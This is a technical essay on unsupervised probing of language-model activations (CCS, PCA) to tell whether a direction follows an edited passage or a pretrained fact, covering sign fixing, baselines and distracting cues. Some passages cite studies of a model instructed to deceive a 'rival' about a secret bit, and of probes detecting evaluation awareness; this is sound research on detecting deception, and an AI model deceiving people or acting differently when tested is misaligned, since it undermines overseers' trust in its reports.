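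Reading activations at the final word has a drawback when that word varies. Marks and Tegmark found that the top principal components sometimes captured the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. This would affect pairs that end in "Dickens" and "Austen". The Yes/No format has only two final words, and the mean subtraction removes their average effect, so the "Yes" or "No" token is the natural place to read. Adding a remark after the verdict is risky. When the input ended with "That's right!", CCS became much less accurate on the last layer of GPT-J, although its accuracy fell less eight layers earlier.

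EleutherAI pick the earliest layer at which the AUROC's margin over 0.5 reaches 95% of its maximum. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.96, this is the first layer at 0.937 or above. The rule requires labels, which should come from consistent items, where they cannot favour either source. Choosing the layer with the clearest result on conflict items would let the experimenter select the answer. It is better still to report every layer, as Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) did in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They fitted CCS throughout 16 models and found that the results varied from layer to layer.

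### Random starts and the eigenproblem version of CCS

PCA and mass means each give the same vector every time, except that PCA's sign is arbitrary. CCS starts from a random vector, so its result can vary between runs. EleutherAI described CCS's effectiveness as highly variable across runs, datasets and models. Schouten and Bloem trained each probe from 30 random starts on nine datasets. At the answer token, accuracy on cities, translations, number comparisons and two sets of reviews barely changed from start to start. On SNLI, which pairs statements with descriptions of pictures, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

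To find out why, they removed one term of the loss at a time. CCS still reached 98% on cities without the consistency term, but fell to 70% without the confidence term. The drop was surprising because the confidence term is only supposed to rule out a constant output of 0.5. Accuracy stayed low even when they blocked that solution in other ways, by fixing the length of θ and by discarding dimensions in which the data do not vary, so the confidence term had to be doing something else.

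Their explanation is that a confident probability requires a large value of θ · x, and the easiest way to get large values is to point θ where the activations vary most. On film reviews, a probe trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and for two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions it is typically about 0.016. In practice, CCS resembles PCA more than its logical motivation suggests. When passage support and the pretrained fact both satisfy the logic, how salient each one is probably influences which one CCS finds.

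Schouten and Bloem propose to measure consistency relative to the size of the scores. They do this in two ways, which amount to finding the unit vector w that minimises one of these quantities:

- Difference form: the sum over all pairs of (w · x⁺ᵢ)(w · x⁻ᵢ)
- Ratio form: the sum of (w · x⁺ᵢ + w · x⁻ᵢ)², divided by the sum of (w · x⁺ᵢ)² + (w · x⁻ᵢ)²

If the two members of a pair score +2 and −2, the product in the difference form is −4. If both score +2, it is +4. Scores of +0.1 and −0.1 contribute only −0.01, so the difference form still favours large features. The ratio form is 0 for exactly opposite scores and 2 for identical ones, regardless of their size.

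Both are eigenproblems, meaning that linear algebra gives the solution directly and no random start is involved. For the difference form, stack the activations x⁺ᵢ as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the activations x⁻ᵢ as the rows of X⁻. The solutions are the vectors w for which

(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) w = λw

and the best direction is the one with the most negative λ. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

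| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest / median / highest | PCA | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities, full stop | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 / 86 / 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51 / 55 / 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46 / 50 / 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

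The new versions match CCS where it is stable and fall between its worst and best runs where it is not. They make the result reproducible, but no more accurate than a good run of CCS. The ratio form also overfits easily, because with only 600 training pairs the ratio can reach 0 without reflecting a real feature.

On the reviews, one eigenvalue λ was much larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs isolated a single feature. The eigenvalues were closer together on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. In COPA, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Its top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, while the next direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. In a set with equal numbers of consistent and conflict items, passage support and the pretrained fact vary independently,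 so two large eigenvalues would be a hint that the model represents both.

RTE is the dataset in the table most like this test, because its task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from a given text. CCS averaged 54% on RTE at either token. Llama-2-7B is small and old, and a stronger model may well do better. Still, an unsupervised direction may not reflect what a passage supports even when nothing contradicts the passage, which is a reason to keep the consistent items and the invented novels in the test.

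### Many directions classify well

A stable, accurate direction may not be the only one. One can run CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets pooled, accuracy was 92% for the first direction and 91% for the second, and it fell only slightly over 20 rounds. But removing a single direction, the difference between the means of the true and false statements, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and a classifier trained on labels to roughly 50%.

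These findings are compatible. Suppose true statements lie around the point (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1). The horizontal and vertical axes each separate the two groups, even though they are at right angles. Removing the diagonal that joins the groups leaves them on top of each other, so neither axis can separate them. Similarly, the 20 directions may each capture part of one difference, and they may sort most statements the same way. But their agreement is known only for the statements on which they were compared. Two directions that agree on consistent items could rank Dickens and Austen differently after the edited entry.

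Untrained directions can also do well. CCS starts from random vectors, and on some of the easier datasets these had an average accuracy of 75%. Part of this comes from choosing the sign afterwards, which turns an accuracy of 40% into 60%. But with 400 test pairs and no signal, that choice raises the average only from 50% to about 52%. The rest is what we would expect if truth is very salient. If truth accounts for half of the total variance in the pair differences, and normally distributed noise spread evenly over all dimensions accounts for the other half, a random direction has an expected accuracy of exactly 75%. If truth accounts for a tenth, the expected accuracy is 60%.

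Random directions don't always do this well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary user conversations. As a control, the study drew ten random unit vectors at every layer of six models, and their AUROCs stayed close to 0.5. An average near 0.5 is expected, because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, because it means that few individual vectors separated the prompts in either direction. For the conflict test, a fair baseline is several hundred random vectors, each with its sign chosen by the same rule as the fitted direction's.

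Two more baselines rule out other explanations. One is to fit the same probe to a model with random weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, mass means then had an AUROC of 0.58 and logistic regression 0.50, compared with 1.0 for both on the trained Llama-3.1-8B. The other is to fit a classifier to the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and on most of them the wording predicted truth barely better than chance.

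In transfer between datasets, however, a wording classifier fitted on "x is larger than y" got every statement of the form "x is smaller than y" wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers make a sentence true when they come first. The mass-mean direction scored 7% on the same transfer in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion one. The 55% is close to chance but far above the wording classifier's 0%. A direction fitted on consistent items and tested on conflict items also needs to be compared with a wording classifier, because the edits change the wording as well as the answer.

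## Fixing the sign and scoring against both answers

CCS and PCA each find a line through activation space but don't identify which end means "true". Reversing the vector leaves PCA's variance unchanged, and a CCS probe that gives the opposite answer on every item can have the same loss. Someone has to choose the sign, and on conflict items that choice determines whether the direction appears to follow the passage or the pretrained fact.

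Burns and colleagues calculate the test accuracy under both signs and report the higher one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* applies the same rule to AUROC. With only one set of labels, this does little harm beyond ruling out scores below 50%. In a conflict test, which has two sets of labels, the rule can reverse the result.

### Opposite labels on conflict items

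When a conflict item has only two candidate answers, its passage label is always the opposite of its fact label, so a direction's accuracies against the two sets of labels add up to 100% on these items.

Suppose a direction favours the passage answer on 312 of 400 conflict items (78%) and the pretrained answer on the other 88 (22%). The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or about 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. A researcher who picks the sign that best matches the fact labels will reverse the direction and report that it recovers the fact 78% of the time, while a colleague using the passage labels will keep the original sign and report that it recovers the passage answer 78% of the time. Both are describing the same line, and more items of this kind could not show which of them is right.

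Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, derives the same relationship for AUROC. The experiment gave a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and told it to report the bit correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival. With a rival, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other. One probe, fitted only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when the model was deceiving rivals, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, fitted with truth labels on both kinds of conversation, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the activations had lost the true bit.

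Scoring against two competing labels adds information when the labels are uncorrelated. *Three Concrete Challenges* scored predictions about political statements against two such labels, factual correctness and political stance. Predictions that matched stance perfectly would match correctness about half the time. Even with a prompt about correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA directions matched the stance labels better. On conflict items with two candidate answers, the labels are opposites, so the second score adds nothing to the first, and the sign has to come from other data.

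### Ways to fix the sign

| Data that fixes the sign | Assumption | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled consistent items | The end that means "true" on consistent items also means "true" on conflict items | The direction barely separates consistent items, or reverses between the two types |
| A third answer known to be wrong | A statement that neither source supports scores near the false end | Something other than its falsehood sets the third name apart |
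| The model's own output, without a conflict | The output is mostly right, and the direction mostly agrees with it | The model is often wrong on these questions |
| "Both" and "either" statements | The direction works on compound sentences | The model handles "and" or "or" poorly |

Labelled consistent items are the best default because their labels favour neither source. A few dozen are enough if the direction classifies 90% of them correctly. If it classifies only 60% correctly, 25 items will give the wrong sign about 15% of the time, and 100 items about 2% of the time. This rule sets the direction's sign but doesn't determine which feature the direction picked up. It also assumes that the true end is the same for every type of statement, but Poulis and colleagues found that the rankings can reverse on negated sentences.

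A third answer avoids that assumption by letting the experimenter fix the sign on edited passages. The experimenter sets aside some questions for this and asks about Dickens, Austen and the publisher, Thomas Egerton. In an idealised case, a direction that follows the passage scores them +1, −1 and −1, and one that follows the pretrained fact scores them −1, +1 and −1. In both cases Egerton scores below the average of the other two, which is 0, and reversing the sign would put him above it. The rule is therefore to choose the sign that puts Egerton below the average. This fails if "Yes" simply scores high for any name in the passage. Dickens and Egerton then both get +1 and Austen gets −1, so the rule reverses the direction and makes it appear to favour Austen.

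Fixing the sign with the model's own output requires no human labels, but the output should come from closed-book or consistent items. Matching the sign to the output on conflict items is circular. If the model gives the passage answer on 95% of these items, a direction that favours the pretrained answer on 78% of them will usually disagree with the output, so the rule will reverse the direction and make it appear to follow the passage.

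Burns and colleagues describe a way to fix the sign, in principle, without labels or outputs. If "Jane Austen wrote it" and "Charles Dickens wrote it" fall at opposite ends, exactly one is true. The claim that both people wrote the novel should then be false, and the claim that at least one of them did should be true. This holds whether the direction follows the passage or the pretrained fact.

### What to report

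Each candidate in a conflict item has a score difference, which is the score of its "Yes" version minus the score of its "No" version. The item counts towards the candidate with the larger difference. This rule picks a candidate even when "Yes" outscores "No" for both candidates or for neither, so those items are worth counting separately. The numbers below are invented.

| | Consistent items, correct | Conflict items, passage answer | Conflict items, pretrained answer | Spread of the passage rate |
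|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, start with the lowest loss | 94% | 78% (±4.1) | 22% | 70–83% over 30 starts |
| PCA | 93% | 75% (±4.2) | 25% | None, as there is one solution |
| Random directions, average of 300 | 58% | 50% | 50% | 36–64% for the middle 95% |
| The model's printed answer | 98% | 85% (±3.5) | 15% | – |

The interval measures how much the result could vary with the choice of test items, for one fixed direction. It treats the items as independent, so resampling whole passages is better when several questions share a passage. The spread measures how much the result depends on the starting point. For the 0.006 above, Jayabahu reports a standard deviation of 0.005 over three training runs of the language model, and warns that this is not a confidence interval.

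Each CCS start needs its own sign, fixed by the same rule. The full list of rates is more useful than the average. If half of the starts give 80% and half give 20%, the average is 50%, which is not the rate for any start. Keeping only the start with the lowest loss would also hide the split.

The table should also state which items each direction was fitted on. Jayabahu tried 14 variants of a system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B and scored each with two probes, one refitted for that variant and one fitted once on a reference prompt. On the same trials of one variant, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the fixed probe had 0.986. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. Comparisons between prompts or item types should therefore use one fixed vector, because otherwise a difference between probes may look like a difference between prompts.

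### Reading the result

Accuracy on consistent items is the first result to check. If it is close to the accuracy of random directions, the sign is nearly arbitrary and the conflict rates have no clear meaning.

When the sign is fixed in advance, a passage rate of 78% means the direction ranks the passage answer higher on most conflict items. That rate is also outside the range of the random directions. A rate of 22% is just as informative, because it means the direction usually ranks the pretrained answer higher. Someone who expected the opposite should not reverse the sign to "correct" the result.

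A rate near half is harder to interpret. With 400 items, the confidence interval around 50% is about 5 points either way, so 46% and 54% are both compatible with no overall preference. The two candidates' scores may be so close that noise determines their order, or the direction may follow the passage for obscure books and the pretrained fact for famous ones, with large score gaps in both cases. Rewording the questions helps to tell these apart, because an order determined by noise will often change with the wording, while a real preference should mostly persist.

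A fixed response pattern can also produce a rate near half. Two of Jayabahu's models each gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, so their answers were false 46.5% and 53.5% of the time, rates that look like indecision. A direction that always scores the longer name higher, or the one that comes first alphabetically, would also produce a rate near half on a balanced set of conflict items. Splitting the results by such properties would reveal the pattern.

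### How often printed answers follow the passage

If a model already answers "Charles Dickens" on most conflict items, we may learn nothing new from a direction that favours Dickens. The simplest output baseline in the Yes/No format compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues also shifted the threshold until half the answers were "Yes", which raised accuracy by about 5 points on average. An even split is appropriate here because we ask about both candidates.

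Free-form replies need the three categories that Tighidet and colleagues use: passage answer, pretrained answer and neither. In *CUB*, a benchmark of how models use context, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) score a reply 1 if it matches the answer in a conflicting passage and 0 otherwise. The average is the passage rate, but a reply that scores 0 could be the pretrained answer, such as Austen, or some third name. They built one of their datasets from facts that Pythia 6.9B had memorised, and found that every model they tested had memorised at least 70% of them. So for some models, up to 30% of the "conflicts" may not contradict anything the model had learned.

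Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five recent models on 450 questions from PopQA. In the first condition, each question came after one sentence that asserted a wrong answer. In the second, the model answered the question unaided before seeing the sentence. The third used 100 of the questions and included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge, not the document. The last three columns give the percentage of replies that agreed with the false sentence.

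| Model | Correct with no passage | Sentence alone | After answering unaided | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

These rates include many questions that the models could not answer on their own, so they may overstate how often a passage overrides a known fact. When the prompt restated Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.3% and 98.2%. Llama also followed false claims more often when the subject was less well known. With the sentence alone, it followed 94.7% of false claims about the least-viewed Wikipedia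 subjects and 72.0% of those about the most-viewed.

An edited passage also differs from a bare sentence. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash about 562 questions with passages in which another entity replaced the original one. The model answered 58.4% correctly, so it followed the passage on at most 41.6%, compared with 97.6% for the single sentences. Telling the model to override the passage when the passage conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 79.3%. With no passage, the model answered only 43.7% of these questions correctly. The altered passages must therefore have helped on some questions, perhaps because they still contained useful clues, and many of the wrong answers may have had nothing to do with the swap.

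Models can follow a plausible passage even when told to ignore it. Sun and colleagues kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer across several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then told GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge in a multiple-choice test. It scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its answer, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. Their questions had more than one defensible answer, which probably made the plausible passages more persuasive than a false claim about who wrote a famous novel would be.

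The passage rate depends so much on the passage, the instruction and the model that a published figure cannot serve as the baseline. The experimenter has to measure it with the same items, model and prompt used for the direction. The scoring method also affects the result. *Three Regimes* used text matching that can miss short surnames. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used language models to grade text written from true and false data. On a five-point scale, one grader's scores were only 0.05 points lower for the text from false data, while another's gap was three to four times as large. When each item has two known names, matching against a list of aliases and checking a sample by hand is safer than relying on one such grader.

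### Comparing the direction with the output

Matching rates do not show that the direction and the output agree on individual items. In the invented results above, the direction favours the passage answer on 312 of the 400 conflict items, and the model prints that answer on 340. Both cross-tables below have these totals.

| | Model prints the passage answer | Model prints the pretrained answer |
|---|---|---|
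| **Close agreement:** direction favours passage | 308 | 4 |
| **Close agreement:** direction favours pretrained | 32 | 56 |
| **No relationship:** direction favours passage | 265 | 47 |
| **No relationship:** direction favours pretrained | 75 | 13 |

Under close agreement, the direction and the output match on 91% of items. The direction favours the passage on 91% of the items where the model prints the passage answer and on only 7% of the others, so it may do little more than predict the coming output. In the other case, the direction and the output match on about 70% of items, the rate these totals would produce by chance. The direction favours the passage on 78% of items whichever answer the model prints, so it must be responding to something other than the output, although that could still be noise on many items.

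Burns and colleagues found a clear case of a direction being more accurate than the model's outputs. They put the verdict in the middle of prompts about Amazon reviews, where the outputs of the model DeBERTa should not be very useful. Those outputs were 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate. In their better-known result, wrongly answered questions earlier in the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs but not that of CCS. This result is harder to interpret because they saw similar effects when the earlier answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

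A cross-table is uninformative if the model almost always prints the passage answer, because the right-hand column is nearly empty. Jayabahu had this problem with a model that deceived rivals on every trial, so the prescribed answer and the printed answer never differed. To fill the column, one could score the same conflict items twice, once with "Answer from the passage only" and once with "Answer from your own knowledge", and check that the printed answers change. If the direction's ranking of Dickens and Austen changes with them, it probably reflects the coming answer. If the ranking stays the same while the printed name changes, the direction is not just tracking the output.

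## What a direction fitted on conflict passages finds

A direction fitted with CCS or PCA directly on conflict items can follow either the passage answer or the pretrained answer, depending on how strongly the model's activations separate each one. The CCS loss itself doesn't favour either answer. Mixing consistent items into the training set also changes the direction.

### Both labels can reach zero loss

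Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe has zero CCS loss. If the property is a rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, this probe gives the "Yes" version of the question probability h(q) and the "No" version probability 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe's averaged answer is h(q).

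When the question "Did Charles Dickens write *Pride and Prejudice*?" follows the edited entry, h is 1 if it records what the passage supports and 0 if it records the fact. h could instead record whether the question has an even number of letters. For each of these three rules, there is a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem covers probes with less extreme probabilities. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p on any subset of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. For example, scores of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.8. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, and each pair's most confident score is 0.1 away from certainty. If a probe follows the passage throughout a mixed set, making this change only on the conflict items produces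 a probe that follows the pretrained fact and has the same loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't show that training would find these probes or that the probes could be linear. A CCS probe is a linear function of the activations, so on new questions it can only use properties that the activations represent linearly. That probably rules out the letter count, but it is much less likely to rule out the passage answer or the pretrained answer, because models can output both. On the training questions the restriction hardly matters, because a linear probe can fit almost any balanced labelling of 600 pairs.

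The remaining difference between the features is their size. Suppose the two members of a pair lie 3 units apart along a passage direction and 2 units apart along a memory direction, centred on zero. A probe vector θ of length 2 along the passage direction gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.002. The same length along the memory direction gives 0.88 and 0.12, for a loss of 0.014. Both losses approach zero as θ grows, but a low loss takes a shorter θ along the direction with the larger gap, so training from a random start will tend to move towards that direction.

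*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* makes the same point with the variance of the pair differences. Large scores with opposite signs raise this variance and lower the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on more items than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

Burns and colleagues found that CCS often worked well with little data and that PCA and clustering also found accurate directions. They took this as an encouraging sign that truth may be relatively easy to find. That is reasonable for datasets in which nothing prominent competes with truth. When a passage is edited to contradict a fact, agreement with the passage competes with truth and has the same logical structure, so a direction being easy to find no longer shows that it tracks the fact.

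### A stated opinion against the text

The experiments closest to this situation put a character's opinion next to the material that the model should judge. Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and three models: Chinchilla 70B, T5-11B and the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, showed a review, and said that Alice thought it was positive or negative. They chose her opinion at random, so it was wrong about half the time. They then made each prompt into a pair, one ending in "I think it is positive" and the other in "I think it is negative". They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

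The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well when the prompts didn't include Alice's opinion. When they did, CCS, PCA and k-means clustering predicted her opinion accurately but classified the reviews poorly. CCS mostly gave this result regardless of its starting point, whereas in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment only some starting points led it to the added word. The result held at every tested layer of Chinchilla. In a plot of the activations, the pairs separated first by Alice's opinion and then, by a smaller distance, by the review's sentiment, so the correct answer was still present in the activations.

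For Chinchilla and T5-11B, one sentence stating Alice's opinion was enough for the unsupervised methods to find it. It wasn't enough for T5-FLAN-XXL, so the experimenters had Alice repeat her opinion in several wordings. With five mentions, the methods usually found her opinion in that model too, although the CCS results varied more between initializations.

The sentence about Alice can affect the difference between the two members of a pair even though both contain it. *Cluster-norm* suggests that this happens because a model may represent a combination of two features along a separate direction. Here the combination would be whether the final word agrees with Alice. It has opposite values in the two members, and the sign of the difference depends on her opinion, so subtracting the means does not remove it. Passage support works the same way in the Yes/No format, where the edited entry is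 identical in both members but the answer it supports or contradicts is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that the direction may only track whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her belief. An edited entry doesn't contain "Yes" or "No", so a direction can't rely on that match here. It could instead track whether the name in the question appears in the passage, which is why the test needs a third name like Thomas Egerton.

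They also ran the experiment on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about passages, with Alice's opinion placed after the passage and the question. The methods again mostly found her one-sentence opinion rather than the right answer, which the passage supplied. The passage's answer may have been easy to override, since accuracy on Chinchilla wasn't high even without Alice. The more important limit is that both sources were in the prompt, as they were with the film reviews. These experiments show that a claim in the prompt can dominate an unsupervised direction, but they didn't test such a claim against a fact that the model had memorised.

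A subtler version left Alice's answer unstated. The task was to choose a text's topic from two options, and the prompt included three worked examples. Alice answered the first correctly, but in the other two she avoided the right answer, "company", explaining that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. The experimenters fixed the sign using only texts about other topics, in effect the consistent items, so that they wouldn't reverse a direction that followed Alice. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS starts predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies while still doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

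*Cluster-norm* could not reproduce this on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, PCA identified the company texts with 100% accuracy despite Alice's examples, and no CCS run adopted her answer. The model's outputs changed much more. The prompt asked it to continue with what "Alice says", and its accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. So the model often gave Alice's answer even though the direction followed the text. The paper suggests Mistral-7B is too small to represent Alice's implied opinion as clearly as Chinchilla does. If that is right, a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one, even with identical prompts.

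### A model with two components

A simple invented model, which does not come from any of these papers, makes the role of the training mix precise. Write the difference between the two members of a pair as

d = s·a + m·b + noise

Here s is +1 if the passage supports "Yes" and −1 if it supports "No", and m is defined the same way for the model's memory. On consistent items s = m, and on conflict items s = −m. The vectors a and b are the passage and memory components. Let a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 2), with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate and "Yes" and "No" equally common. These values make the passage component more salient by assumption.

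If a fraction c of the training items are in conflict, the average of s·m is 1 − 2c, and the covariance matrix of the differences is

[10, 6(1 − 2c); 6(1 − 2c), 5]

The table gives the first principal component for four training mixes.

| Conflict items in the training set | Covariance matrix | First principal component | Variance along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | [10, 6; 6, 5] | (0.83, 0.55), parallel to a + b | 14.0 |
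| 25% | [10, 3; 3, 5] | (0.91, 0.42) | 11.4 |
| 50% | [10, 0; 0, 5] | (1, 0), parallel to a | 10.0 |
| 100% | [10, −6; −6, 5] | (0.83, −0.55), parallel to a − b | 14.0 |

When all the items are consistent, the passage and memory components always occur together, and PCA returns their sum. When a quarter of the items conflict, it still returns a blend. When half conflict, the passage and memory vary independently, so PCA can separate them. The first principal component is then the longer of the two, which is the passage component here but would be the memory component if the lengths were swapped. The second principal component is the other source, with a variance of 5, so both principal components are worth scoring against both sets of labels.

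When all the passages conflict with the pretrained fact, PCA returns the difference a − b, which separates the passage answer from the pretrained answer very well because it uses both components. But the sign of any PCA direction is arbitrary, so either answer can end up labeled true.

The Alice experiment resembles the 50% row because Alice's opinion was random and so unrelated to the review's sentiment. The model predicts that PCA will find the larger component and leave the smaller one visible within each group. Farquhar and colleagues' plot of the activations showed this pattern.

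The result in the 50% row is this clear only because a and b are at right angles. If b still has length 2 but points along (1.2, 1.6), it overlaps with a, and the first component at 50% tilts about 13° from a towards b. It then matches the passage on about 92% of conflict questions, down from 99.9%. Schouten and Bloem distinguish two meanings of a feature's direction. One is the vector along which the activation moves when the feature changes, which is a for the passage. The other is the vector at right angles to the boundary between the feature's two values. For the passage, this second vector is at right angles to b, so memory could not affect the score it gives. When a and b overlap, the two vectors differ, and PCA finds neither.

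### What a third answer decides

A third answer that both sources reject seems to offer a way out of the sign problem at 100%. For a question about Egerton, s and m are both −1, so the average pair difference is −a − b. Its product with the fitted direction is

(a − b) · (−a − b) = |b|² − |a|²

With lengths of 3 and 2, this is 4 − 9 = −5. Egerton falls at the negative end, as a wrong answer should, so the rule keeps the direction a − b and the passage answers count as true. If the lengths were 2 and 3, the product would be +5, so the rule would reverse the direction and the pretrained answers would count as true. Setting the sign with the third answer therefore favours the longer of a and b. Labelled consistent items give the same result, because their average differences are a + b and −a − b. The formula holds for any angle between the two components.

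This choice is defensible if the question is which source is more salient, but the conflict rate gives almost no information about how much more salient it is. Suppose a has length 3 and b has length 2.9. The direction a − b, with its sign fixed as above, agrees with the passage on practically every conflict question. If b's length rose to 3.1, the direction would agree with memory on practically every one, so a small change in salience would move the passage rate from near 100% to near 0%.

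Accuracy on consistent items shows when the two components are nearly equal in length. With lengths of 3 and 2, the direction a − b gets 92% of consistent questions right, but with lengths of 3 and 2.9 it gets only 56% right. The sign is also unreliable in the second case, because the average over 25 questions about third answers would point the wrong way about 24% of the time. A direction fitted only on conflict items can therefore appear to favor one source clearly on those items, even when the choice between the two sources is close to a coin toss. An equal mix of consistent and conflict items is a better training set, at least for comparing the two components.

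The model omits the many other features in real activations, some of them larger than either component. The lengths of a and b may also vary with the layer, the passage and how well known the fact is. No experiment described so far has measured both lengths for edited passages, so the values of 3 and 2 don't show which source a fitted direction would follow.

### Cues that change the answer without a passage

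Newer experiments on Llama 3.1 8B show which kinds of cue can outweigh correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. Other versions added extra punctuation to one solution or changed its tense.

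| Cue added to the maths problems | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| A different tense | Within 2 points of the original |

The methods included CCS, PCA, probes trained on easier labelled questions and plain prompting, so the problem isn't specific to unsupervised directions. The study's explanation, inferred from the accuracies, is that the model represents agreement with the professor more prominently than punctuation or tense. The study did not measure the size of each feature separately.

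On the study's political statements, which came from a fact-checking website, most methods' predictions matched political leaning whether the prompt asked about leaning or factual correctness. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether a comment from a news site was sexually explicit, nearly every method's predictions matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

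One possible remedy is to combine many principal components, because truth may be in one of the later ones. The study combined 128 or 256 of them, with weights based on either agreement among the components or an easier labelled dataset. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in their summary that these ensembles avoided political leaning on the political statements but did not solve the problem with the news comments. That fits the two-component model, where the second source is still available after PCA has found the first. But the experimenter needs a way to know which component to trust, and agreement among components can favour whatever feature most of them share.

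These cues differ from an edited passage. The professor's answer is a bare assertion with a hedge in front of it, while the Dickens entry is a whole text that treats the claim as settled. The model has to work out the right answer to a new maths problem, without writing any intermediate steps in this study, and that answer is probably a weaker rival than a fact as familiar as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Political leaning is even less like an edited passage, because it is another property of the statement rather than another source's answer to the question. The maths result is therefore more relevant. It makes it plausible that an assertion in the prompt could compete with the correct answer, but doesn't show which would be larger for a well-known fact.

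### Normalising within clusters

*Cluster-norm* proposes a way to remove distracting features before fitting. The method averages the activations of the two members of each pair and groups similar averages into clusters. It then applies the usual mean subtraction separately within each cluster and divides by the standard deviations.

Averaging the two members of a pair is meant to cancel anything that flips between them, including truth, so that the clusters reflect only what the members share. In the random-word experiment, clustering would ideally put prompts with "Banana" in one cluster and prompts with "Shed" in another. The added word would then be constant within each cluster, so it would combine with the final verdict in the same way in every pair, and the subtraction would remove that combination.

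The table shows the accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews for Mistral-7B, averaged over 50 fits.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Normalisation within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

Classifiers trained with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice, so clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. The exception was PCA with Alice, where accuracy hardly changed, though Alice had also lowered it less. Her opinion generally had a weaker effect on these models than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On Phi-2, a small model, clustering made the results with Alice worse, and *Three Concrete Challenges* found that it brought no appreciable gain for CCS or PCA when a professor endorsed one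 of the solutions.

Clustering also made no real difference when the instructions changed. On a set of claims that often trick models, telling the model to interpret each claim literally and avoid common myths raised PCA's accuracy from 66% to 79%, with either normalisation. The instruction seems to have changed how the model represented the answer itself, so there was no separate distraction to remove. An instruction like "Answer from the passage only" could likewise change the lengths of a and b, and normalising the activations afterwards would not undo that.

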